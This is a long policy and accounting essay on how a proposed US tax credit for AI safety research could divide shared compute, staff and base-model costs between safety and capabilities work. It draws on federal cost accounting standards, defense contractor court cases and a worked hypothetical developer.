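# Allocating shared compute, staff and infrastructure between AI safety and capabilities work

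## Why a safety subsidy needs rules for shared costs

Companies that develop large AI models do two broad kinds of technical work. Capabilities work makes models better at tasks such as writing software or doing mathematics. In safety work, researchers look for ways models fail or cause harm and try to prevent them. They test models for dangerous skills, study their internal workings (interpretability) and train them to act as their developers intend (alignment). A developer pays the full cost of its safety work while much of the benefit goes to the public, so lawyers and advocacy groups in the United States have proposed safety subsidies. These are tax credits, grants or other public payments that rise with a developer's spending on safety work.

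Such a payment depends on how much the developer spent on safety, which is hard to measure because safety and capabilities work share almost everything. They run on the same cluster, a large group of AI accelerators (specialised chips) connected in a data center, which may train a new model one month and run safety experiments the next. Many researchers do both kinds of work. Every team uses the same software to schedule jobs and track experiments, and the same security staff protect the company's models from intruders. Both kinds of work also start from the same base model, the general model produced by the main training run, so a team that studies deception in a frontier model cannot begin until somebody has trained one.

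Economic theory tends to overlook the difficulty of dividing shared costs. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) formally models developers racing to build a new system. Each developer buys a single input, computation, and chooses how to divide it between performance and safety. A real company's accounts contain no figure for that division until someone chooses a rule for calculating it, and different rules give very different answers.

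### The vocabulary of shared costs

In accounting, a cost objective is anything whose cost someone wants to know. For a bakery that sells bread to shops and makes wedding cakes to order, it could be one cake or a week's bread.

A direct cost is identified with one final cost objective. In a bakery, the sugar flowers on a cake are a direct cost of that cake. An indirect cost is identified with two or more final cost objectives, or with an intermediate one, such as a cleaning department that serves the rest of the shop. A rule then divides the indirect cost among the final objectives. The rent is indirect because bread and cakes both need the building.

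To avoid needing a separate rule for every bill, the baker groups rent, electricity and cleaning into a cost pool. The measure she uses to divide the pool is the allocation base. If she uses oven-hours and cakes take a fifth of them, cakes are charged a fifth of the pool. If she uses floor space and the decorating tables fill half the room, cakes are charged half, even though the rent and the baking are the same.

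The cost of the sign over the door is harder to divide, because the sign draws in customers for both bread and cakes. It is a joint cost, meaning the cost of one item that serves several uses at once, so measurement can't show how much of it belongs to each use.

Two more terms can be defined without dividing up shared costs. Incremental cost is the amount by which total cost would fall if one use were dropped. If the baker gave up cakes, she would save the sugar and the decorator's wages, but she would still pay the rent and keep the sign. Stand-alone cost is what one use would cost by itself, so a cakes-only bakery would pay for its own premises, oven and sign. The difference between the two figures is the shared cost, and anyone who sets a single price for the cakes must decide how much of it to include.

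As long as the baker pays every bill herself, her choice of rule affects only her own planning. If the city offers to refund a quarter of the cost of wedding cakes, she has a reason to prefer floor space to oven-hours, because it assigns more of the shared cost to wedding cakes. Cost shifting means moving recorded cost toward an activity whose costs someone else pays. A firm can do this by relabelling costs, changing its allocation bases, or changing the way it does the work.

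In an AI company, the salary of a researcher who works only on interpretability is a direct cost of safety work. The cluster is an indirect cost, and chip-hours are the obvious basis for allocating it. A chip-hour is one accelerator reserved or used for one hour, and the choice between reserved and used hours affects the allocation. The base model, at several hundred million dollars, is a shared cost with no obvious basis for allocation.

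### The 2025 proposal for a tax credit

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short March 2025 memo from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a safety subsidy, mainly a 25% tax credit for "qualifying investments" in research on AI security and responsible development. The group argues that commercial pressure pulls money toward fast deployment. It cites, among other evidence, OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute to a safety team that the company disbanded within a year. A credit would lower the net cost of the neglected work.

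Eight areas of research qualify:

- AI security, meaning protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorized access
- alignment
- safety in the narrower sense of robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- transparency, including interpretability
- governance and risk management
- data privacy
- fairness
- human-AI collaboration

The developer must spend more on these areas than it did the year before. It must publish the findings, redacted where security requires it, and maintain a published safety policy describing how it assesses risks and responds to incidents. The Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, and could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Federal Trade Commission on definitions and eligibility. The memo recommends that the credit lapse after ten years, so that Congress has to review it.

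*AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's explainer for the same group, gives the example of a fictional developer, Matrix, that earns $1 billion before tax and makes $40 million of qualifying investments. Haykel describes a quarter of those investments, $10 million, as a portion of income that becomes exempt from tax.

An exemption is worth much less than a credit of the same size. A credit comes off the tax bill, so a $10 million credit is worth $10 million to a company that owes at least that much. An exemption comes off taxable income, so at the federal corporate rate of 21%, exempting $10 million saves Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent on the research. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, also mentions a credit and a deduction as alternative forms of the same idea, though at this tax rate a credit is worth almost five times as much as a deduction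 of the same size. Haykel offers the exemption only as one example of how the benefit might work, and the memo refers throughout to a 25% credit, so Haykel probably means a credit in the ordinary sense. For developers that run at a loss and owe no tax, Haykel suggests a credit that the government pays out in cash or that the developer can sell or transfer.

Haykel says the requirement to outspend the previous year is meant to reward new investment and avoid subsidizing what developers already do. But in the Matrix example, the 25% credit applies to the whole $40 million, not just the increase over the previous year. Matrix would get the full credit if it had spent $39 million the year before, but nothing if it had spent $40 million. When a developer's spending is close to the previous year's, a small change in recorded spending can therefore decide whether it gets the entire credit.

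Neither document contains a rule for shared costs. The eight areas describe research topics rather than kinds of expense. A tax official who accepted that a project was alignment research would still not know whether its qualifying cost included the chips it ran on, the idle time of those chips, a share of the security team, or any of the money spent on the model under study. The problem is clear in AI security, because a system that prevents theft of a model protects both the safety experiments and the commercial product.

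A two-page memo can't fairly be expected to include accounting regulations, and the power to set definitions could in principle cover them, but the safeguards the group did include would not fill the gap. Haykel calls publication a straightforward way for third parties to assess whether the scheme promotes meaningful research. Readers of a paper can judge whether the research was real and whether it was good, but they can't see what it cost, and the credit is a percentage of that cost.

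### Existing tax law and the bills since 2025

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes research and development as the most favored type of investment in the American tax code. Companies can choose between a regular credit of 20% and an alternative credit of 14%, and can also deduct the costs immediately. Americans for Responsible Innovation meant its credit to complement these incentives. But developers get little practice in separating safety from capabilities work under the existing incentives, since both can count as research.

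Existing tax rules address whether computing costs qualify for the research credit. Section 41 of the tax code allows the credit on some payments for the use of another party's computers. Treasury regulations exclude a computer of which the taxpayer is the "primary user", to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the rule. The tax scholar Andrew Leahey supported the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), arguing that AI companies reserve capacity in someone else's data center, which is not the same as owning the building. He would presume that such a company is buying a service unless it bears the risks of ownership. This change would settle which bills count toward the credit, but not how to split a bill between two research programs, which a safety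 credit would also require.

The group first planned to attach its credit to the 2025 budget reconciliation package. Axios reported at the time that Republican lawmakers would probably find a financial incentive more palatable than regulation. The package passed in July without the credit. It instead gave developers a full deduction for domestic research costs, which applies equally to safety research and any other kind. The Senate Finance Committee had listed the deduction among the bill's business tax provisions, and according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2025), it will add more than $141 billion to the federal deficit over ten years.

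No later bill appears to have taken up the credit. The closest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), which would create a credit for teaching employees to use, manage and build AI systems. The credit would cover 30% of training expenses, up to $2,500 per employee a year, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*. Larger bills have focused on oversight. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* (June 2026) mainly describes proposals for a federal standards center, incident reporting by large developers and limits on state laws. In October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law. Anthropic's draft deals with testing, public reports and outside evaluators. In early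 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) counted it as one of several competing proposals.

The credit's sponsor has moved in the same direction. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, without mentioning tax.

The subsidy OpenAI requested in late 2025 would have gone to shared infrastructure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a proposal to extend a 35% credit for chip manufacturing to data centers and servers. Such a credit doesn't require separating safety costs from capabilities costs, because it subsidizes both.

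The idea of a safety credit survives mainly in academic work. In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a dedicated credit for AI safety research, along with incentives for buyers of secure products and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers. They estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki's review of an earlier draft, they would begin with broad but verifiable categories of safety spending and refine them as the field matures, since waiting for perfect measures would favor capabilities in the meantime. They concede that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge the claims. Starting broad is reasonable when it is unclear which research counts, but it is riskier for shared costs, because a broader category lets a company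 claim more of its ordinary operating costs as safety spending.

### One developer and two claims

A hypothetical developer illustrates how much money is at stake. Its cluster costs $1 billion a year and offers 400 million chip-hours, of which the company uses 320 million. Training the base model takes 120 million, capabilities research 120 million, serving customers 48 million and safety research 32 million. The remaining 80 million chip-hours go unused, since some capacity is always lost when jobs fail or wait for one another.

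The developer employs 1,000 technical staff at a total cost of $600 million, or $600,000 each. Sixty work only on safety, 100 spend 40% of their time on it, and 840 do other work. Shared services such as security, internal software and administration cost a further $200 million. The company spends $1,800 million in all.

Its tax department could put in either of the following claims for the same year's safety work.

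| | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $80m: 32m chip-hours at $2.50 | $100m: 32m chip-hours at $3.125 |
| Staff | $36m: the 60 dedicated people | $60m: those 60, and 40% of the time of 100 others |
| Shared services | none | $20m: 10% of $200m |
| Base model | none | $60m: 16% of $375m |
| Total | $116m | $240m |
| Credit at 25% | $29m | $60m |

The two compute figures differ only in how they treat idle time. Dividing $1,000 million by all 400 million available chip-hours gives $2.50 per chip-hour. At that price, the 320 million chip-hours used account for $800 million, and the company bears the other $200 million as the cost of spare capacity. Dividing by only the used chip-hours gives $3.125 and spreads the cost of idle time over everyone who ran a job. Both prices are defensible, because a safety team does not cause all of the cluster's idle time but does need some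 spare capacity to run experiments when it wants to.

The narrow claim leaves out the 100 people who divide their time between safety and other work. Together they do as much safety work as 40 full-time researchers, at a cost of $24 million. To claim that cost, the company would have to prove that they spend 40% of their time on safety, so a cautious accountant might leave it out. When their safety work is included, safety takes up the equivalent of 100 of the 1,000 staff, which is the basis for charging it 10% of shared services.

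The last line is the most debatable. At $3.125 an hour, training the base model cost $375 million in chip-hours. After training, the company used 200 million chip-hours on research and on serving customers, and safety research accounted for 32 million of those, or 16%. The same share of the training cost is $60 million. The safety team needed the model, but the company would have trained it even if the safety team had never existed, so one could argue that the right share is zero.

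A bolder accountant would claim more than either of these amounts by adding part of the salaries of the people who trained the base model. If the developer dropped its safety research and could shrink its cluster and payroll to match, it would save $80 million on compute at $2.50 a chip-hour and $60 million on staff, before any saving on services. This incremental cost of $140 million is above the narrow claim and well below the broad one. A 25% credit would therefore cover about 21% of the incremental cost under the narrow claim and about 43% under the broad claim. In a year when the cluster contract is fixed and the company can save only on staff, a $60 million credit would refund the entire payroll of the safety work.

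The two claims differ by $31 million a year for a single developer doing the same research. Without running any more experiments, a developer could also pass the test of spending more than the year before by switching from the narrow method to the broad one.

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama and co-author of *Racing to Safety*, calls the difficulty of telling safety investment from general capability development the most serious objection to research subsidies of this kind. He replies that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, and they would risk their reputations if they tried. He adds that he and Eyal-Cohen have designed attestation and audit mechanisms to address the concern.

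This argument partly answers the concern about diversion, but it doesn't cover the case above, where the developer diverts nothing. The company runs the same experiments with the same people, and its accountants choose the more favorable of two ordinary methods. That takes no elaborate scheme and gives anyone involved little reason to be embarrassed. An audit helps only if the auditor has a rule to check the claim against. With good logs, she can confirm that safety research used 32 million chip-hours. But whoever writes the credit has to decide whether those hours cost $80 million or $100 million, and whether the claim can also include $60 million for the base model.

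Arbel expects a credit to sway a research director who is deciding where to send the next team of engineers or cluster of chips, which suggests that the rule should aim at that decision. A payment toward a base model that the company would have trained anyway does little to change it, which counts against the broad claim. But the narrow claim would distort the decision, because the credit would cover a researcher who works only on safety and not one who spends two days a week on it. A company could then get more credit by moving its safety work into a separate department, whether or not the research went better there. Both claims also depend on counting the 32 million chip-hours as safety research, though many of the experiments behind them may have improved the product as well.

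## Deciding which projects are charged as safety work

The 32 million chip-hours in both claims are the total for many separate projects, each of which someone at the developer classified as safety research. To check those classifications, an auditor needs to know what counts as one project and needs a written rule for which costs belong to it. American defense contractors have argued over such rules since the 1970s, because the government helps pay for only some of their research.

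### The project as the unit

The Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) are the US rules on how large government contractors measure costs and assign them to contracts. Under CAS 420, the standard on research in *Part 9904—Cost Accounting Standards* (1992), the contractor keeps an account for each research project. It charges to that account whatever would be a direct cost if the work were for a customer, such as engineers' time, plus a share of overhead. Efforts too small to matter individually can share one account.

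One company warned that small contractors might lack the systems to track research costs by project. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's staff had visited more than 50 contractors and found that all of them already did so, according to the Board's *Preambles to Cost Accounting Standard 420* (1979). The Board also considered linking research costs to product lines but dropped the idea. The Defense Department had tried it before 1970 and reported "endless arguments with contractors" over where one product line stopped and the next began. The two sides usually settled by describing a product line that covered all the work in the plant.

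The eight research areas in the Americans for Responsible Innovation memo resemble product lines. "Alignment" has no clear boundary, and an official who had to argue about it with a developer might also end up with a definition that covered most of the company's work. A project has a plan, a start date, named staff and an account code, so they can at least argue about one decision at a time.

Projects have weaknesses too. A developer can define a project so broadly that it covers both a safety evaluation and the product training it informs. AI researchers also run many small experiments, and opening an account for each would be tedious. Grouping them is sensible, but experiments that may not count as safety work would end up in an account named "miscellaneous safety experiments".

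### Independent research and who pays for it

CAS 420 defines independent research as effort "neither sponsored by a grant, nor required in the performance of a contract". The effort must also be basic or applied research, development, or the study of new systems and concepts.

The wording about contracts can shift large sums between a contractor and its customers. If a contract requires some research, the cost is a direct cost of that contract, and either the customer pays it or the contractor takes the loss. Independent research goes into a cost pool that the contractor spreads over all its contracts, usually on the same base as its general administrative expenses. Suppose a shipyard does nine-tenths of its work for the Navy, under contracts that reimburse its costs, and spends $10 million designing a ship for a private customer. If it charges the design to the private contract, the Navy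 pays nothing. If it charges the design as independent research, the Navy pays about $9 million. The Board reported that the government reimbursed 90 large companies about $1.2 billion in 1978 for independent research and the preparation of bids.

Contractors also prefer the pool because of intellectual property. A customer who pays for development may get rights in the results, and the contractor may then be unable to keep those results from competitors. A contractor that charges the work as independent research can recover part of the cost from the government and still own what it invented. Thomson/West's *Decision On Accounting For IR&D Costs Has Important Implications* (2006) drew attention to this link between accounting and intellectual property.

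### Newport News: requirements a contract leaves unsaid

Newport News Shipbuilding built ships for the Navy and, in the 1990s, contracted to build double-hulled tankers for commercial customers. From 1994 to 1999 it charged the tankers' design and development costs as independent research, which passed them to the Navy as overhead. The government sued in February 2003 under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover three times its losses plus penalties. The Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against Newport News Shipbuilding for Alleged Fraud* (2003) put the amount charged to the Navy at more than $72 million. It also alleged that the company continued the practice after senior staff and its outside consultant, Arthur Andersen, warned in 1995 that it could lead to a False Claims Act suit.

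In *U.S. v. Newport News Shipbuilding, Inc.* (2003), Judge Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia put the disputed sum at about $74 million. He ruled that a contract can require work it doesn't mention. A contract to deliver ships requires designing them, because they can't be delivered otherwise. *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* (2005), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the test he adopted as a bright line based on timing, under which necessary work can be independent research if done before the parties sign but belongs to the contract if done afterward. Otherwise, he reasoned, a contractor and its customer could leave plainly necessary work out of the contract, and the exclusion would mean nothing.

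The company settled six days after the opinion and agreed to pay $60 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Northrop Grumman to Pay $80 Million for Overcharging the U.S* (2003). Northrop Grumman had bought the shipyard in 2001. The $80 million in the title includes $20 million to settle an unrelated case about target drones.

### ATK Thiokol: only what the contract specifically requires

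In 1995 ATK Thiokol, a maker of solid rocket motors, decided that its Castor IVA-XL strap-on booster would sell better after two technical changes and a test firing. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries wanted the motor for a Japanese launch vehicle. It was willing to pay for fitting the motor to that vehicle but refused to pay for improvements that would also help ATK sell to others, and the contract the companies signed in October 1998 followed that division. According to the Court of Federal Claims' decision in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* (2005), by October 1999 ATK had spent $5,015,915 on the fitting work, which it charged to the Mitsubishi contract, and $3,134,249 on the upgrade, which it put into its indirect cost pools.

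ATK had told the government in writing that it treated research as a direct cost only if a contract specifically required it, a contract paid for it, or the work had no reasonably foreseeable benefit to more than one cost objective. Government reviewers accepted this practice repeatedly between 1990 and 1997. In April 1997 ATK sent the contracting officer a proposed agreement on the upgrade, with a warranty that no Castor contract would list the upgrade in its statement of work. It kept separate account codes for the upgrade and the fitting. In March 1999 the officer nevertheless moved to disallow the cost, reasoning that the Mitsubishi contract required the upgrade because ATK could not have delivered the motors without it.

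The Court of Federal Claims sided with ATK in November 2005. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2005), it held that the parties' intent determines, case by case, what a contract requires. The statement of work and the price list both left out the upgrade, and ATK had followed its disclosed practice.

The government appealed, and the Federal Circuit upheld the result in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* (2010). The judges found the phrase "required in the performance of a contract" ambiguous and its drafting history unhelpful. In 1971 the drafters of the original Pentagon regulation proposed to exclude work done "in support of" a contract, but changed this to "required in performance of" after industry objected that it was too broad. They then declined industry's request for "specifically required", and later made no change when the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit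 office, asked for "implicitly required".

The judges relied on the definition of bid and proposal costs (the money a contractor spends competing for work), which contains the same phrase. Under an official interpretation of the standards, a proposal that an existing contract specifically requires relates only to that contract, while all other proposals relate to the contractor's whole business. The judges saw no reason to give the same phrase two meanings, so they concluded that research also belongs to a contract only when the contract specifically requires it.

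The government had warned that contractors would "game the system" by moving the costs of commercial contracts onto public ones. The judges answered that the government supports independent research because it wants contractors to do work that serves many customers, so it should expect to share the cost of research that has commercial uses. They added that under the government's reading, the first buyer of a new product would bear the development cost of the whole line, which would either overburden that contract or guarantee that it lost money.

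The argument about the first buyer is stronger, and it shows a weakness in the *Newport News* test. ATK had spent about $1.75 million on the upgrade by September 1998, just before it signed with Mitsubishi, and spent the remaining $1.38 million or so afterward. Dividing the costs at the signing date would split one engineering program in two for no technical reason. It is also unclear which date to use, because the contract covered work from August 1997, and dividing the costs there would have charged most of the upgrade to the Mitsubishi contract.

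But the judges' answers don't refute the gaming argument. Mitsubishi got a motor that depended on the upgrade, so it had no reason to object when the contract left the upgrade out. By July 2004 it was still the only customer that had bought one, although ATK had named 30 potential customers in 1995 and ten potential buyers had come to watch a test firing. ATK seems to have expected a wider market in good faith, but the rule would also benefit a company that only pretended to expect one. Before the appeal, Crowell & Moring advised contractors to state as clearly as possible in new contracts which work was included, and suggested that they check old negotiation records before reclassifying past costs. That is sound legal advice, but it also shows how quickly contractors' wording can change when a rule depends on it.

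### When a law or a release takes the place of the contract

For a safety subsidy, the requirement usually comes from a law or from a decision to release a product. Suppose a law requires a developer to test each new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks before selling it. Under the *Newport News* reading, any work the company must do to release the model is a product cost. Under the *ATK* reading, only the tests the law specifically requires count as a product cost, and the rest can count as research.

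One reason not to carry the *ATK* rule over unchanged is that a safety subsidy has a narrower aim. The Defense Department wants contractors to do research with wide uses, including commercial ones, while a safety subsidy is meant to get developers to do work they would otherwise neglect. Wide usefulness is a good reason for the Department to pay for research but a poor reason to subsidize it as safety work, because companies already want to do research that improves many products.

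The other reason is that a developer doesn't write the statute that requires its tests, so it can't leave a test out the way ATK and Mitsubishi could leave the upgrade out of the contract they wrote. It can lobby for general wording, though. A duty to take "reasonable precautions" doesn't specifically require any test, so under the *ATK* rule every test would remain eligible for the subsidy.

Tests that a company has promised to run are harder to classify. The proposed credit would require a developer to publish a safety policy, and the developer might promise in it to run certain tests before every release. If the tax authority treated that promise as a requirement, the tests would no longer qualify for the credit, and the company could regain it by deleting the promise. It would be better to disqualify only tests required by someone outside the company, even though the public would then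 pay for some tests that the company would have run anyway to protect its own release.

### Three tests on three projects

A written rule could sort projects by why the developer did the work (a purpose test), who gains from it (a benefit test), or whether the developer would have done it without the subsidy. Suppose the invented developer's 32 million chip-hours consist of 2 million for an interpretability study, 6 million for the tests that the imagined law requires, 8 million for monitoring its training runs, and 16 million for other safety research.

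The monitoring figure is based on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The paper says this share varies substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, which some kinds of training do on a large scale. If the invented developer monitors 40 million chip-hours of inference in its training runs, monitoring at 20% uses another 8 million chip-hours.

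| | Interpretability study | Legally required testing | Monitoring of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost at $2.50 a chip-hour | $5m | $15m | $20m |
| Did the developer do it for safety? | Yes, on the project plan | Partly; it also wants to sell the model | Yes |
| Who gains? | Other researchers, if it publishes; perhaps the product | The public and the product | Mainly the training run, and the public if the run is dangerous |
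| Would it do the work anyway? | Nobody can tell | Yes | Probably |

**Purpose** is the easiest test to apply because an auditor can read the project plan, but the company that claims the money also writes the plan. If a team studies why a model gives wrong answers with great confidence, one manager would call the work honesty research and another would call it product reliability, though the experiments would be the same. If the plan has to exist before the work starts, as ATK's proposed agreement did, nobody can reword it when the tax return is due, but people can still choose their words in advance.

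Legally required testing has a mixed purpose, since legislators require it for safety and the company does it to get permission to sell. If charging depended on a project's "main" purpose, officials would have to guess at motives.

Monitoring easily qualifies as safety work, but its cost is a percentage of the work it covers, so it grows whenever the company trains more. A 25% credit on a 20% overhead would return 5 cents for every dollar of monitored inference compute, a small and perverse subsidy for training. A developer that doubled its monitored training would also double this part of its safety spending, and could spend more on safety than it did the previous year without starting any new safety projects.

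**Benefit.** ATK used a test of this kind, based on whether work had a foreseeable benefit to more than one cost objective. For safety work, the natural version is whether anyone besides the product's owner gains. But good safety research often improves the product too. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it easier to sell. Excluding every project that improves the product would rule out some of the most useful safety work and give researchers a reason to keep their findings from the product teams. If any gain to safety were enough to qualify, almost all capabilities work would count, because a more able model makes fewer mistakes. The cost could be divided in proportion to the benefits, but nobody has a way to measure them.

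The decision also depends on when officials judge the benefit. ATK's Castor seemed to have a wide market in 1995, but by 2004 it had turned out to have only one customer. Officials reward optimistic forecasts if they judge the benefit at the start, but if they wait for the results, they penalize research that was worth trying and failed.

The benefit test works better for required testing, because it suggests a division like the one between ATK's upgrade and its fitting work. A new method for measuring whether models can assist cyberattacks can benefit every later model, and other developers if the company publishes it. Running that method on the model due out next month benefits that release. Developing the method is therefore a research project and running it is a product cost, even if the same staff do both in the same week.

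The same reasoning applies to monitoring. The compute a company spends watching one training run is a direct cost of that run. Research on better monitoring would be a separate project.

**Would it be done anyway?** This test comes closest to the reason for having a subsidy, but nobody can observe whether the work would have happened without one. The test is easy to apply to testing that the law already requires, since a credit would only refund the cost of complying. Tests beyond the legal minimum could still qualify, which gives the developer a reason to describe that minimum as narrowly as it can.

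OpenAI took on its monitoring costs without any safety credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the company regards the cost as part of internal research and will not pass it on to customers. At least one developer would therefore do the work without credit, but this is weak evidence about a company with less money, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI would monitor more of its work if someone shared the cost. The company has not disclosed what share of its total compute the monitoring covers.

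An official assessing the interpretability study would have to rely on the developer's past spending. A company that had funded an interpretability team for years would get little or no credit, since it would evidently keep funding the team anyway, while a rival that had never hired interpretability researchers would get full credit for its first study. Developers that expected such a credit would have a reason to delay projects until it took effect.

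Each test depends partly on motives or forecasts, so a rule based on facts that an outsider can check is safer. The rule could exclude work that a law or an outside contract specifically requires, and any cost that belongs to a single training run or release. It could admit other safety projects if the developer had opened an account and filed a plan before the work began. The hypothetical developer could still charge the interpretability study as safety work, but not the required tests or the monitoring. Its safety compute would fall from 32 million chip-hours to 18 million, and the compute cost in its narrow claim would fall from $80 million to $45 million.

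This rule would pay for an interpretability study that the company had planned to do anyway, but not for extra monitoring that the company might have added with a subsidy. It would also give the company a reason to classify running a test as developing one. The 6 million chip-hours of required testing would earn a credit of $3.75 million if they counted as test development, so an auditor would want to know how many of those runs changed the test and how many only produced a score for the release.

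## Measuring and charging the use of a shared cluster

After an official decides which projects count as safety work, she still needs to price the chip time they used. If she accepts all 32 million safety chip-hours that the hypothetical developer counted in both of its original claims, those hours could cost from about $3 million to almost $160 million, depending on the accounting rule. CAS 418, the US contract accounting standard on direct and indirect costs, provides a procedure for narrowing such a range.

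### From cost pools to chip-hours

A contractor first writes down which costs it treats as direct and which as indirect, and must then follow that policy. It groups the indirect costs into homogeneous pools, in which every cost has a similar relationship to the work it supports. A mixed pool is also allowed if splitting it would make no material difference to anyone's bill. In one illustration, *Part 9904—Cost Accounting Standards* allows a business to put building ownership, maintenance and utilities into one occupancy pool, because every department that occupies space needs all three. In another, a business that combines machining with assembly has to separate them, because one product may need a lot of machining and hardly any assembly.

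The costs of a cluster's accelerators, electricity, cooling and building can go in one pool, but storage may need its own. Suppose storage accounts for $100 million of the hypothetical cluster's $1 billion cost, and safety researchers' files fill 4% of the storage. If a single pool is divided by used chip-hours, safety pays 10% of the total, or $100 million. With two pools, it pays $90 million for chips and $4 million for storage, or $94 million in total.

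Networking is harder to charge for. A developer buys very fast links between servers so that thousands of chips can train one model together, but an experiment on eight chips inside one server barely uses them. Counting the data each job sends would measure consumption, but the expense comes from the size of the largest jobs. A separate cost pool for the links, charged only to jobs that span several servers, reflects that cause more closely.

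The contractor then divides each pool, ideally using measured consumption of the resource as the base. If it can't practically measure consumption, it uses the output of the pool's activities, adjusted if some units of output take more resources than others. If it can't measure output either, it uses a surrogate that varies with the service received, usually a measure of the receiving department's activity. Pools that contain a lot of supervision of labor follow different rules, but machine-hours are still an appropriate base when such a pool consists mainly of depreciation, maintenance and utilities. Under either set of rules, a cluster's costs are therefore divided by chip-hours.

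All three kinds of measure have a use in an AI company. A training job holds whole chips, so the company can measure its use in chip-hours. Many researchers also send questions to a shared copy of a model, which serves several teams at once on the same chips. The practical measure there is output, counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The company weights the count by model because a large model needs more chip time for each token. For a bank of test machines that nobody meters, the company might use headcount.

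Safety's share at the hypothetical developer would be 10% whether measured by headcount or by used chip-hours, but only by coincidence. Hiring ten safety theorists who never ran a job would raise its share of headcount without changing its share of chip-hours. A subsidy would also give the developer some control over which measure applies, since consumption is "unavailable" if the company has chosen not to log it. A safety credit would therefore have to require claimants to log consumption.

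The base must also include the hours of everyone who uses the service. In another illustration, a machining department leaves out the hours it works for other parts of the company when it divides its overhead, and the contractor has to include them. If the hypothetical developer left out the 48 million chip-hours that serve customers, it would divide $1 billion by 272 million hours instead of 320 million. The price would rise to $3.68 per chip-hour and safety's bill to $118 million.

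### Old chips, new chips and shared runs

One contractor in the illustrations weights its floor space by type, because a square foot of office costs more to provide than a square foot of warehouse. Chip-hours need similar weights. Suppose half the developer's used hours are on new accelerators that cost three times as much per hour as the old ones. An old chip-hour then costs about $1.56 and a new one about $4.69. If safety researchers get 24 million old hours and 8 million new ones, their compute costs $75 million, a quarter less than the unweighted $100 million. Without weights, a developer could move its safety team onto aging hardware and still report the team's compute at the average price.

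The weights could instead reflect how much computation each chip does. If the new chips are four times as fast, this would lower safety's bill to $70 million. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose converting all chips to a single unit, such as the Nvidia H100, and publishing the conversion ratios. They want outsiders to be able to verify a slowdown in AI development, which requires measuring computation. A subsidy repays costs, so cost weights suit it better, as in the floor-space example.

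In another example, the manager of one contract has arranged a flight on a company aircraft, and the manager of a second contract joins it. The contractor divides the cost between the two contracts, even though the plane would have flown anyway. On a cluster, a safety team that studies the output of a product evaluation might be in the second manager's position. If the evaluation took a million chip-hours at $3.125 each, an even split would charge the safety team about $1.6 million for a run whose cost it barely increased.

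CAS 418 requires only that cost shares be in "reasonable proportion" to benefit or cause, so they need not be equal. Equal shares would let a safety team attach one small measurement to the main training run and claim half of its $375 million cost. A cautious rule would charge the safety team only for the hours it added, unless both teams had planned the run together before it started. Whether safety work should also be charged for part of the base model is a separate question.

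### What the scheduler records

Chip-hours are fairly easy to count, because the software that runs a cluster already has to decide whose job runs next. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, records each job's user, account, chips, start and end times, and outcome. An accountant can add up the chip-hours under the safety projects' accounts if each project has an account and researchers pick the right one.

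Dean and Larsen propose that companies keep a fuller log. For each research job, it would include the code and datasets, the agent that started the job and any further jobs that it launched. Recording the agent and the further jobs matters because people no longer start all the jobs themselves. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, September 2026), Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. For each monitoring job, the log would identify the monitored workload, so an auditor could charge the monitoring to the training run it belongs to.

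A third-party auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is 19 million of the chip-hours the hypothetical developer used, more than half of its safety total. That error might be tolerable for their purpose, since the slowdown in their example cuts capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%. It is too large for a tax claim, which would need closer checks on the safety accounts.

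Even with a perfect log, someone must decide whether to count reserved hours or used hours. A researcher may hold 64 chips all afternoon while she reads the results of a ten-minute experiment. Slurm's basic accounting counts all of that time, because nobody else could use the chips. This makes sense for the company's own planning because it discourages hoarding, but a subsidy based on reserved hours would reward hoarding. If the safety team reserved another 8 million hours on chips that would otherwise stand idle, at $2.50 an hour it would add $20 million to the claim and $5 million to the credit. Hours in which the chips are computing are a better base for a subsidy, although a team could still inflate them by running pointless jobs.

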